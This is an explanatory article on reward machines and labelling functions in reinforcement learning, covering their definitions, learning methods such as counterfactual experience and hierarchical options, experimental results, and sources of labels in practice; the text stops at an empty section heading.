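# Reward machines, labelling functions and the reliability of their labels

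## What are a reward machine and a labelling function?

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes the rewards for a reinforcement learning agent. It has a small, fixed set of internal states and a rule for moving between them. Its input is a stream of high-level events, such as "the agent has reached the coffee machine", and its output is a reward at every step. A separate component, the labelling function, determines which events have occurred. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* as a way to specify tasks that unfold in stages. The automaton receives events only through the labelling function, so the rewards can be no more accurate than the labels.

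### Reinforcement learning and the Markov assumption

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour through trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as a position on a map, and picks an action a. The environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number, the reward r(s, a, s′). The set S of states, the set A of actions, the probabilities p, the reward function r and a discount factor γ make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of such a problem. The agent does not know p or r at the start. It learns a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks run in episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and then a new one begins.

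The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A discount factor below 1 makes a late reward worth less than an early one, which encourages the agent to finish quickly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

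"Markov" means that the present state carries all the relevant information. This is usually a mild assumption about how the environment changes, since where a robot ends up depends on where it is and what it does. The assumption is more restrictive for rewards. The function r takes only s, a and s′, so the same step must earn the same reward whatever happened before it. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. In their example, a coffee delivery should count only if somebody had asked for coffee beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps.

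### Why delivering coffee needs a memory

The standard example for reward machines, the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, also involves coffee. An agent moves up, down, left or right between squares. Some squares contain a coffee machine, the mail or an office, and four are marked A, B, C and D. Others contain decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without breaking anything.

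*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives coordinates for a version with 12 columns and 9 rows, in which the agent observes only its own position. The office is at (4, 4). Suppose the agent stands at (4, 5) and moves down into the office. This step should earn a reward of 1 if the agent visited a coffee machine earlier, because it then completes the task, and 0 otherwise. The state, the action and the next state are identical in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) can return both rewards. The reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history of the episode.

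Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state records, as Gaon and Brafman point out about a similar coffee task in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2020). If the state includes a "has coffee" variable as well as the position, the reward becomes Markovian. Bacchus and colleagues treated enlarging the state as the general remedy, but warned that finding a good way to do it takes "considerable cleverness". A cruder remedy is to give the agent its last few observations, but Murphy notes that this cannot capture long-range dependencies. For example, a window of ten steps does not record that the agent collected coffee forty steps ago. A reward machine adds one variable with finitely many values and an explicit rule for updating it.

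### Propositions, labels and the labelling function

The designer first chooses a set P of propositions, which are named high-level facts that are true or false at each step. The office gridworld has eight propositions: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. Each is true when the agent is on a square of that type. A label is the set of propositions reported as true at one step. An agent arriving at a coffee machine produces the label {coffee}, and an agent arriving on a bare square produces the empty label {}. Eight propositions allow 2^8 = 256 labels, and 2^P is the usual notation for the set of all labels.

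The labelling function L supplies the label for each step. In the definition that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, settled on, it has the form

L : S × A × S → 2^P

so it takes the state before the step, the action and the state after it, and returns a set of propositions. The 2018 version was narrower, L : S → 2^P, and looked only at the state the agent had reached. The wider form can express events that no single state reveals. An agent that walks into a wall in the gridworld stays where it is, for example, and its position afterwards is the same as if it had arrived there normally. The square it ends on cannot settle whether the proposition "hit a wall" is true, but the squares before and after the move can: if they are the same, the agent hit a wall.

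The labels from an episode form a label stream, or trace. Each label describes only one step, so on the step after the agent picks up coffee, the label is empty again, although the agent still has the coffee. The automaton keeps track of whether the agent has it.

### The machine itself

Formally, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, which stand for stages of the task.
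- u₀ is the initial machine state, a member of U.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U. It may be empty, in which case the task never ends.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the current label, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward function. It comes in two forms.

In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ returns a fixed number for each machine state and label. The machine therefore turns a sequence of labels into a sequence of numbers of the same length. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a mining task in which the ore's purity and market price vary, so the payments are random and an ordinary reward machine cannot represent them.

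In the general form, δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] assigns each machine state a reward function, which computes the reward from the state, action and next state. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed this for a simulated robot called HalfCheetah, which had to run back and forth between two points as many times as it could in 1,000 steps. The robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step for the force it applied to its joints. The penalty depends on the exact forces, which vary continuously, so a finite set of true-or-false propositions cannot represent them.

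Given a labelling function L, any simple machine can be written as a general one by defining the reward function for machine state u as δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Not every general machine can be written as a simple one, which explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, state that reward machines cannot represent even Markovian tasks without an appropriate labelling function. Both are right, because the first statement is about the general form and the second is about simple machines. If a task rewards reaching one particular square and no proposition identifies that square, a simple machine cannot detect that the agent has reached it. The general form can, because its reward function takes the environment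 state as input.

The coffee task needs only a simple machine with two states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee", plus a terminal state:

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee, and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, and no decoration | terminal | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
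| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

Only one of the six rules gives a nonzero reward. The mail and the locations A to D are not in any rule's condition, so they do not affect the machine. A different task in the same building, such as patrolling A, B, C and D in order, would use a different machine with the same labelling function.

### One episode, step by step

Parac and colleagues work through a short successful episode. The agent starts at (4, 6), with the reward machine in u₀. A coffee machine is one square to the left.

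| Step | Move | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, to (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right, to (4, 6) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down, to (4, 5) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down, to (4, 4) | {office} | terminal | 1 |

(Parac and colleagues also give the starting square a label, which is empty and leaves the machine in u₀.) Toro Icarte and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their gridworld experiments. With that value, the return from the start of this episode is 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729.

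If the agent skips the coffee and goes straight down twice, the labels are {} and {office}. The machine is still in u₀ when the office label arrives, and u₀ has no rule for the office, so the machine stays in u₀ and gives a reward of 0. The episode continues, and the agent can still go back for the coffee.

Suppose the agent collects the coffee, takes another route and steps on a decoration. The label is {decoration}, the machine moves from u₁ to the terminal state, and the episode ends with no reward. The machine gives no penalty for stepping on the decoration, and it doesn't need one to make avoiding decorations the best policy, because ending the episode removes the chance of earning the only reward. Other designers do add a penalty. Parac and colleagues assign −1 to unrecoverable failures when learning reward machines from data, and in *Lecture 2* of a course on reward machines, Alechina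 and Logan draw a coffee-and-mail machine that gives a reward of −∞ for stepping on a decoration.

The 2018 machine for the same task had four states and no terminal set. Breaking a decoration sent it to an ordinary state that it could never leave and where the reward was always 0, which gives the same return. The only other difference was that its rule for the office gave a reward of 1 whatever else the label contained, while the later rule also requires that "decoration" be absent. The two rules agree on a map where no square holds both, but for the label {office, decoration} the older machine gives 1 and the newer one gives 0.

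### The product state

To act well in this task, the agent needs to know the machine state as well as its own position. At (4, 6), the best move is left, towards the coffee, if the machine is in u₀, but down, towards the office, if it is in u₁. A policy that depends only on the square cannot reliably choose the best move in both cases. The agent therefore chooses its actions based on the product state ⟨s, u⟩, the pair of environment state and machine state, and its policy becomes π(a | s, u).

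Over these pairs the reward is Markovian again. Moving down from ⟨(4, 5), u₁⟩ always pays 1, and moving down from ⟨(4, 5), u₀⟩ always pays 0. The history that distinguished the two cases is now part of the state. The movements remain Markovian too. While the task is running, the probability of going from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ under action a is

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

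The environment's transitions are unchanged, and the machine state updates deterministically from the label. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in this enlarged Markov decision process as in the original problem with the reward machine attached. Standard learning algorithms, which rely on Markovian rewards, can therefore run on the enlarged process without modification.

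Pairing each square with a machine state enlarges the state space. The 12-by-9 office has 108 squares, and two non-terminal machine states double that to 216 pairs. This is still far smaller than the number of possible histories, which grows with every step the agent takes. The number of pairs stays fixed because the machine keeps only the part of the past that affects the reward. It moves to u₁ when the agent finds the coffee, whether that took three steps or three hundred.

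### The labelling function is assumed to be right

The labelling function appears in the transition rule above, so it affects both the reward and the part of the agent's state that records progress. The original definition does not specify where L comes from or how often it errs. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat L as given, along with the states and actions, and their learning algorithm takes it as an input. They define the machine's input at each step as the set containing "exactly those propositions" that are true, so a label that included an event that had not happened, or omitted one that had, would fall outside the definition. Parac and colleagues call a labelling function that meets this requirement a "perfect labelling function", and they find that most work on learning reward machines from data assumes one.

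Parac and colleagues also require the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. If the designer of the office task had left "decoration" out of P, every label could be accurate and the machine would still reward deliveries in which the agent broke ornaments. Krug and Neider note that in practice somebody has to write the labelling function, and that it has to be general enough to serve many tasks in one environment but specific enough for each of them.

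In the office gridworld, none of this causes trouble because the labelling function is a lookup from coordinates to symbols, and whoever drew the map already knows every entry.

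## Why write a reward as an automaton, and how does a learner use it?

Most reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a black box. The agent takes a step and receives a number, but has no access to the rule that produced it. Toro Icarte and colleagues find it reasonable to treat the environment's transition probabilities this way, since nobody may know them, but see less reason to do so with rewards. An agent cannot perceive reward in the world by itself, so a programmer has to write the reward function, even for a robot in a real building. If the programmer writes "coffee first, then the office" as a reward machine and gives it to the learning algorithm, the algorithm can use the two stages from the start, and the agent doesn't have to infer them from a reward it rarely reaches.

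Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) add in *LTL and Beyond* that people find rewards hard to write in the usual form. The environment state may be an image, and a programmer cannot easily express "the freezer is open" in terms of pixels. Propositions give the programmer more suitable terms for writing the reward.

A programmer can still specify the wrong reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a designer may forget to penalise a side effect, or that an agent may find an unintended way to collect the reward. They say that reward machines do not solve this problem in general.

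### What a reward machine can express

A reward machine can give different rewards to two histories if a regular expression can distinguish them. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. They describe the regular languages, which are exactly the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. This covers much of what designers want to reward, such as completing a sequence (coffee, then office), repeating a loop (patrol A, B, C and D, then start again) or obeying a prohibition (never step on a decoration). A machine can also make one requirement depend on another, as in Camacho and colleagues' example of a game character who must stay in the shed until daylight if it is night.

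A designer can specify the task in a formal language and have software compile it into an automaton, instead of drawing the automaton by hand. One such language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In LTL, the coffee task is roughly "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office, and always no decoration". Compilers already exist for many of these languages, so Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format. A designer can write in any of several variants of LTL, or in regular expressions, and translate the result into a reward machine. The same learning algorithms then work for all of these languages, and a designer can combine rewards written in different ones.

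*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) argues that a machine compiled automatically from an abstract formula may give the learner little information about the task's structure. A more detailed specification gives more, but its author may fix an order of steps that the task does not require.

### Counting, and remembering combinations

A reward machine's main limitation is that it cannot count indefinitely. Suppose an agent should deliver exactly as many parcels as it collected. If it can never collect more than five, six states are enough to record the number. If there is no maximum, no finite machine will work, because two different counts must eventually lead to the same state, and from then on the machine gives the same rewards for both. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar example, a reward that depends on how many times a proposition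 has been true.

Even tasks within the limit can need large machines. A machine for delivering both coffee and mail, collected in either order, needs four non-terminal states: neither, coffee only, mail only, and both. Collecting n items in any order takes 2ⁿ non-terminal states, one for each combination the agent might be carrying, while collecting them in a fixed order takes only n + 1. For ten items, this means 1,024 states against 11. On the office map with its 108 squares, the learner would face 110,592 product states if the items could be collected in any order and 1,188 if the order were fixed.

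A designer can therefore make learning much easier by prescribing an order, but may rule out the quickest route in doing so.

### Q-learning over product states

The simplest learning method treats the machine state as one more variable. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a number q(s, u, a) for each product state and action. This Q-value estimates the discounted return if the agent takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards what the agent has just experienced:

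q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the episode, the term with γ is zero. While learning, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes takes a random one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use this method as their baseline. It converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every product state. But it doesn't use the machine's rules, so what an agent learns about reaching the office with coffee doesn't help it learn to reach the office with mail.

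### Counterfactual experience

Q-learning has a useful property: it is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the best policy from steps that some other policy generated. Toro Icarte and colleagues exploit this with a method they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). When the agent moves from s to s′ by action a, the algorithm knows the label, and it knows the rules of the machine. It can therefore work out the next machine state and the reward for every machine state the agent might have been in. For each ū in U, it generates the experience

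⟨s, ū, a, r̄, s′, ū′⟩, where ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and r̄ = δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′))

and applies the Q-learning update to all of them. (This is the version for simple machines. In the general form, r̄ is δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′).)

This example uses the coffee machine from the previous section, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all Q-values starting at 0. An agent without coffee stands at (4, 5) and moves down into the office, so the label is {office}.

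| Machine state in the update | Next machine state | Reward | New Q-value of "down" at (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, the actual one | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 |
| u₁, counterfactual | terminal | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

The agent learns nothing new from the actual experience, but the counterfactual one raises the value of going to the office with coffee. Suppose the agent, still without coffee, walks down the same column again from (4, 6). The step to (4, 5) has an empty label, so the machine would stay in u₁, and the Q-value of "down" at ⟨(4, 6), u₁⟩ becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The step into the office then raises the value at ⟨(4, 5), u₁⟩ to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The correct values are 0.9 and 1, so the agent has partly learned how to deliver coffee before ever picking any up. Under the baseline, all these values would stay at 0 until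 the agent happened to find the coffee and then the office in one episode.

The counterfactual experiences are valid because the machine state does not affect how the agent moves. Going down from (4, 5) leads to (4, 4) with the same probability whether or not the agent has coffee, so each counterfactual experience has the right transition probability. The usual proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy therefore still applies. However, the method uses the same label in the update for every machine state, so a wrong label corrupts all of those updates.

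The 2018 paper used a slightly different version, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. The two versions behave identically if the Q-values are stored in a table. With neural networks they differ, because QRM uses one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. Both can also share experience between tasks. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machines for three office tasks have 13 states in total. An agent that passes the office while on patrol updates all 13 Q-functions, so it also gets better at deliveries.

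### Hierarchical learning

Another approach, hierarchical reinforcement learning, breaks the task into subtasks. Each subtask has an option, which is a policy together with conditions for when it may start and when it stops. Toro Icarte and colleagues derive the options automatically from the reward machine, with one for each transition between a pair of machine states. Their coffee-and-mail machine gives nine options, five for transitions that change the machine state, such as "get the mail when you already have the coffee", and four for staying in the same state.

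Each option learns from the machine's ordinary reward plus a bonus when the machine moves to the intended state, and optionally a penalty when it moves to a different one. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state. It also takes the environment state as input, so it can learn to send the agent first to whichever is closer, the coffee or the mail. The algorithm trains all the options at the same time, again with counterfactual experience.

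This tends to produce a decent policy quickly, but not always the best one, because each option is trained to finish its own subtask as soon as possible. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The coffee option learns to go to the nearer machine, so the trip takes 15 steps instead of 9. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 instead of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. More training does not help, since the option is already optimal for its subtask.

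### Shaping the reward with the machine

The coffee task pays only at the very end, which gives the agent little to go on. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if the additions come from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the reward machine alone. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the learner could choose any label it liked, and solve it by value iteration, which repeats the following update until the numbers stop changing:

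v(u) ← max over labels σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ))]

Terminal states have the value 0. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, v(u₁) = 1, because the label {office} gives an immediate reward of 1, and v(u₀) = 0.9, because the label {coffee} leads to u₁. The potential is Φ = −v. Each step that leaves the machine in the same state then gives a reward of 0.09 in u₀ and 0.1 in u₁, which is a small incentive to get the coffee.

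With shaping, stepping on a decoration gives a reward of 0.9 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁, even though it ends the task in failure. Toro Icarte and colleagues point this out and explain that the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential, so failure cannot have a different one from success. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same 0.9 to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. For example, an agent that breaks a decoration on its first step receives 0.9, and an agent that wanders around forever without coffee receives 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9² × 0.09 + …, which is also 0.9. But an agent that is still learning encounters the immediate bonus first. The method is also limited to simple reward machines because it has no access to rewards that depend on the environment state.

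| Method | Q-value updates per step | Keeps the guarantee of an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning over product states | one | yes |
| Counterfactual experience | one per machine state | yes |
| Hierarchical learning | one per option, plus the higher level | no |
| Shaping, added to either of the top two | no change | yes |

The guarantees hold for Q-values stored in a table. With neural networks, none of these methods has one.

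### Results with correct labels

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four environments. In the office gridworld, the agent had to complete four tasks without breaking a decoration. The tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A to D. Over 60 runs, counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal behaviour on all four tasks and far outperformed the baseline. Hierarchical learning improved even faster at first but settled on worse policies. Shaping helped the baseline and counterfactual experience but made hierarchical learning worse, and the researchers are not certain why.

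The ranking was similar in a larger gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft, where the agent collects raw materials and makes things from them. To make a bridge, for instance, the agent must collect iron and wood in either order and then visit the factory. The experiment used ten such tasks on ten random maps. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe plain Q-learning as hopeless in this environment because rewards are so rare.

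The measure affects how bad the hierarchical policies look. If the best policy takes 100 steps and the hierarchical one takes 104, the hierarchical policy scores 0.96 relative to the best policy on average reward per step, but only 0.66 on discounted return with γ = 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues chose average reward per step for this reason.

The remaining environments have continuous states, so the agents used neural networks instead of tables. In "water world", the agent is a ball that must touch other moving balls in a given order of colours. Methods that used counterfactual experience again found the best policies, but this time shaping made every method worse when the agent learned all ten tasks together. CRM performed about as well as QRM but needed a much larger network.

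On the lap-running task from the previous section, which uses the simulated HalfCheetah robot, agents with counterfactual experience completed 9 laps on average by the end of training and hierarchical agents about 6. The hierarchical agents ran at full speed up to the turning point and overshot it, while the agents with counterfactual experience learned to brake beforehand. The baseline, DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

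Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the robot's second task to favour the hierarchical method. The robot had to pass four markers to reach a distant point, and the only large reward came at the end. Hierarchical agents reached the point in under 90 steps. Agents using counterfactual experience reached it in 120 steps in some runs but were unreliable. Counterfactual experience helps most when the agent can achieve one subtask by accident while attempting another, which does not happen when a robot has not yet got past the early markers.

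The extra updates take computing time. With all four office tasks, a run took 2.9 seconds for the baseline, 32.1 for counterfactual experience and 38.6 for hierarchical learning. In water world with all ten tasks, the runs took 3.1, 23.4 and 37.1 hours. The methods need fewer steps in the environment, which makes the extra computation worthwhile if those steps are expensive, as they are for a physical robot.

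All of these experiments used correct labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems, and that if a detector fails with some known probability, "it is unclear what the next state of the reward machine should be".

### The machine as memory

So far the agent has known the full environment state and needed the machine only because the reward depended on the past. In many problems the agent sees only part of that state, so it also needs memory to predict what will happen next. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), which extends a 2019 conference paper, uses the machine state as that memory.

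Their running example has three coloured rooms joined by a hallway. A button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating it earns a reward of 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. A machine with a single state can calculate this reward correctly by giving 1 whenever the label includes "ate a cookie". But a single state cannot record what has happened, so an agent in the hallway cannot tell from it whether to go to the button, the green room or the blue room.

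A machine with four states does much better. They stand for "no cookie", "a cookie in one of the two rooms", "a cookie in the green room" and "a cookie in the blue room". If the agent presses the button and then finds the green room empty, the machine moves to "blue". Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine *perfect* if its state, together with the current observation o and action a, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does:

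Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

With a perfect reward machine, an optimal policy over pairs of observation and machine state is provably optimal for the original problem. A perfect machine is guaranteed to exist whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, which are probability distributions over the environment's states.

In the experiments, the program was given a correct labelling function and had to find the reward machine from recorded episodes. The competitors were A3C, ACER and PPO, three deep learning algorithms with recurrent neural networks as memory, and a deep Q-network (DDQN) that received the last ten observations. All four also received the labels. The machine-based agents reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and a nearly optimal one in a task where a symbol in one room indicated where to go. They also did far better than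 the competitors in a third task, which involved finding keys for two doors. The competitors beat random behaviour but made little progress on any of the three tasks, even though the plots show their best runs and the median run for the machine-based agents. The rooms are less than ten steps apart, so the last ten observations gave the deep Q-network enough information in principle, but it failed to use it.

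Partial observability also undermines counterfactual experience, which was justified because the machine state has no influence on what happens next. Here, the machine state carries information about hidden facts. If an agent enters the green room and sees a cookie, that experience is impossible in the state "no cookie", so using it to update that state would teach the agent something false. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the problem by skipping an update if the label has never followed the same situation in that machine state. But in another of their examples, a button switches off a hidden force that pushes the agent downwards. The same labels are possible with the force on or off, just with different probabilities, so the filter lets the misleading experiences through.

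### Larger machines and better ones

Later work has mostly tried to overcome the limits described above: machines that grow too large, machines that prescribe too much, and tasks that no finite machine can represent.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) keeps machines small by letting one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. A machine for making a book can call the machines for paper and leather, in either order. No machine may call itself, even indirectly, so every hierarchy has an equivalent ordinary machine. But the number of states in the ordinary machine can grow exponentially with the depth of the nested calls. In tests with handwritten machines, agents also learned faster with the hierarchy than with the equivalent ordinary machine.

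If a reward machine is too restrictive, a policy can be optimal for the machine and still be a poor way to do the task. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of an agent that can build a bridge either from wood and iron at a factory or from wood and grass at a toolshed. If the machine describes only the iron bridge, the agent will learn the best way to build an iron bridge, even if it starts next to a field of grass. Varricchione and colleagues instead use a planning program to find every plan for the goal, and build a "maximally permissive" machine that accepts all of them. They prove that the best policy for this machine is at least as good, from every starting point, as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan.

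The tests used maps of 41 by 41 squares. In one task, the goal was to get gold or a gem, and the gem was the better choice from where the agent started. The agent with the permissive machine fetched the gem in 60 steps. An agent whose machine described only the rope-bridge route to the gold needed 63 steps, and one restricted to the iron bridge had not managed the task after 10 million training steps. Learning took longer with the permissive machine in all three tasks, as one would expect from its size. The permissive machine also depends on the choice of propositions. If "grass" is missing from the description of the environment, the planner cannot find the rope bridge.

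For tasks that need unlimited memory, *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a list in which the machine can read and change only the top entry. The paper's example is a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and then leave by the same route. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and takes one off for each reversed move on the way out. A machine with finitely many states and no stack could not do this for arbitrarily long paths.

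Learning is difficult because the stack becomes part of the product state, and with four directions and up to 20 moves there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. An agent that sees only the top entry has five cases to distinguish, counting the empty stack. This is enough in the maze, because the top entry determines the next move. In the experiments, only this agent learned to solve all three sizes of maze, which were 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. The agent that saw the whole stack solved only the smallest. Varricchione and colleagues also tried counting reward automata, a 2024 alternative that uses counters instead of a stack. These can represent an even wider class of tasks, but the counters need exponentially many values to store a path as a number, and the agents that used them solved the smallest maze at best.

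Other recent work changes what a person has to supply. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) recovers a machine from the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally, without access to the rewards or the machine states. In Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines, the condition on each transition is a formula over the raw observation, such as a range of coordinates, so the designer does not need to write a separate labelling function. Their agents matched the results of existing reward machine methods. This approach suits environments whose observations are already meaningful numbers, but with camera images, something still has to turn pixels into a label such as "the agent has the coffee".

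## Where do the labels come from in practice?

In most published experiments with reward machines, the labels come from the simulator. The office gridworld has its lookup table, and a robot simulator stores the exact position of every object. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use a hand-written labelling function of this kind. Nothing stores these facts in a real building, so the labels must come from sensors, a trained classifier or a general-purpose AI model.

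| Source of labels | What it needs | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the simulator's state | A simulator that exposes its variables | Programming time for each environment | Bugs, and tests that hold only on the map the programmer had in mind |
| Sensors with thresholds | A measurable quantity that goes with the event | Hardware and calibration | Labels that flicker near the threshold |
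| Trained classifier | Examples with correct labels | Collecting and labelling the examples | Mistakes in situations unlike the examples |
| Code written by a language model | The same simulator access, and a description of its variables | A few calls to the model, and someone to check the code | Plausible code that tests the wrong condition |
| Vision-language model | Images, and a question in plain words for each proposition | Computing time for every image | Near-perfect labels for some propositions and useless ones for others |

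### Thresholds and classifiers

DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, used thresholds to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk in different gaits. They defined four propositions, one per foot, each true when that foot is in the air. Their machine for trotting has two states and gives a bonus whenever the robot switches from one diagonal pair of raised feet to the other. DeFazio and Zhang wanted the robot to lift its feet properly, so the machine changes state only if the raised feet are at least 5 cm above the ground. A foot at 4 cm is in the air but does not count as raised, so the threshold is part of the task's definition.

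The simulator supplied exact foot heights. A real robot would have to estimate them, and when a foot is near 5 cm, small errors could switch the label on and off from one time step to the next. This robot chooses an action 24 times a second, so there would be many chances for that to happen.

A threshold can also apply to a more abstract quantity than height, such as the distance between the features of two states. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) represents each proposition by a prototypical state and treats the proposition as true when the current state's features are close enough to the prototype's. The designer doesn't have to find a physical quantity for each event, but the features must separate the situations that matter.

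Many events can't be detected with a simple measurement. *SERL* (2024), which describes a software suite for robot learning, gives the example of inserting a component into a circuit board, where the gripper's position can show whether the robot has succeeded if the gripper holds the component rigidly. Most tasks, however, require the robot to judge success from camera images. A classifier can do this by returning the probability that the event has happened, given an image. To use the classifier with an ordinary reward machine, the designer must also choose the probability above which the event counts as true.

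The classifier needs examples, even to label a single proposition. The 2021 paper *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* used 6,400 labelled images for a classifier that detects whether a robot has grabbed a cube, in a scene with two cubes on a table. The images came from ten capture sessions, each with 200 successes and 440 failures, and the position of the robot's arm changed between sessions to add variety. The classifier's mistakes may not stay rare, since an agent can learn to seek out states that fool it.

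### Ground-Compose-Reinforce: learning the labels from limited data

Li and colleagues tested how much an agent could do with a fairly small set of labelled examples. They recorded episodes with the correct label at every step and trained a neural network to predict which propositions were true in each state. A designer could then write any reward machine over those propositions. The agent practised the new task using the network's labels and calculated rewards from them, without seeing a correct label or a true reward again.

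Li and colleagues also used the recorded episodes to train another network to estimate how close the agent was to making each proposition true or false. They combined these estimates to shape the reward, taking the minimum where a transition required two propositions together and the maximum where either was enough.

The researchers used two simulated environments, GeoGrid and DrawerWorld. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid containing a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. Its training data came from 5,000 episodes of random movement, each 100 steps long. DrawerWorld has a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. The researchers steered the arm by hand for 350 episodes and deliberately handled no more than one box per episode.

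In GeoGrid, the agent scored 1.00 out of 1 both for visiting three triangles in a given order and for visiting three colours in order while avoiding triangles. It scored 0.94 for visiting all six objects in a prescribed order of colours. In DrawerWorld, it learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which nobody had done in the training data. It scored 0.61 on a harder task, which was to find and lift a green box that might be in a closed drawer. The three baselines learned whole tasks instead of single propositions. Two imitated the recorded behaviour and one learned to predict the rewards directly. None averaged more than 0.05 on any task.

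Li and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels were, but they compare the rewards the agent calculated for itself with those it would have received under correct labels. In GeoGrid, the two were almost identical. However, both environments made labelling easy. The GeoGrid "images" encode the colour and shape in each cell directly, and in DrawerWorld the agent receives the positions of the objects and the gripper as a list of numbers. The training labels also came from a function that a programmer still had to write by hand. Li and colleagues suggest that human annotators could provide these labels instead.

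### ARM-FM: a language model writes the code

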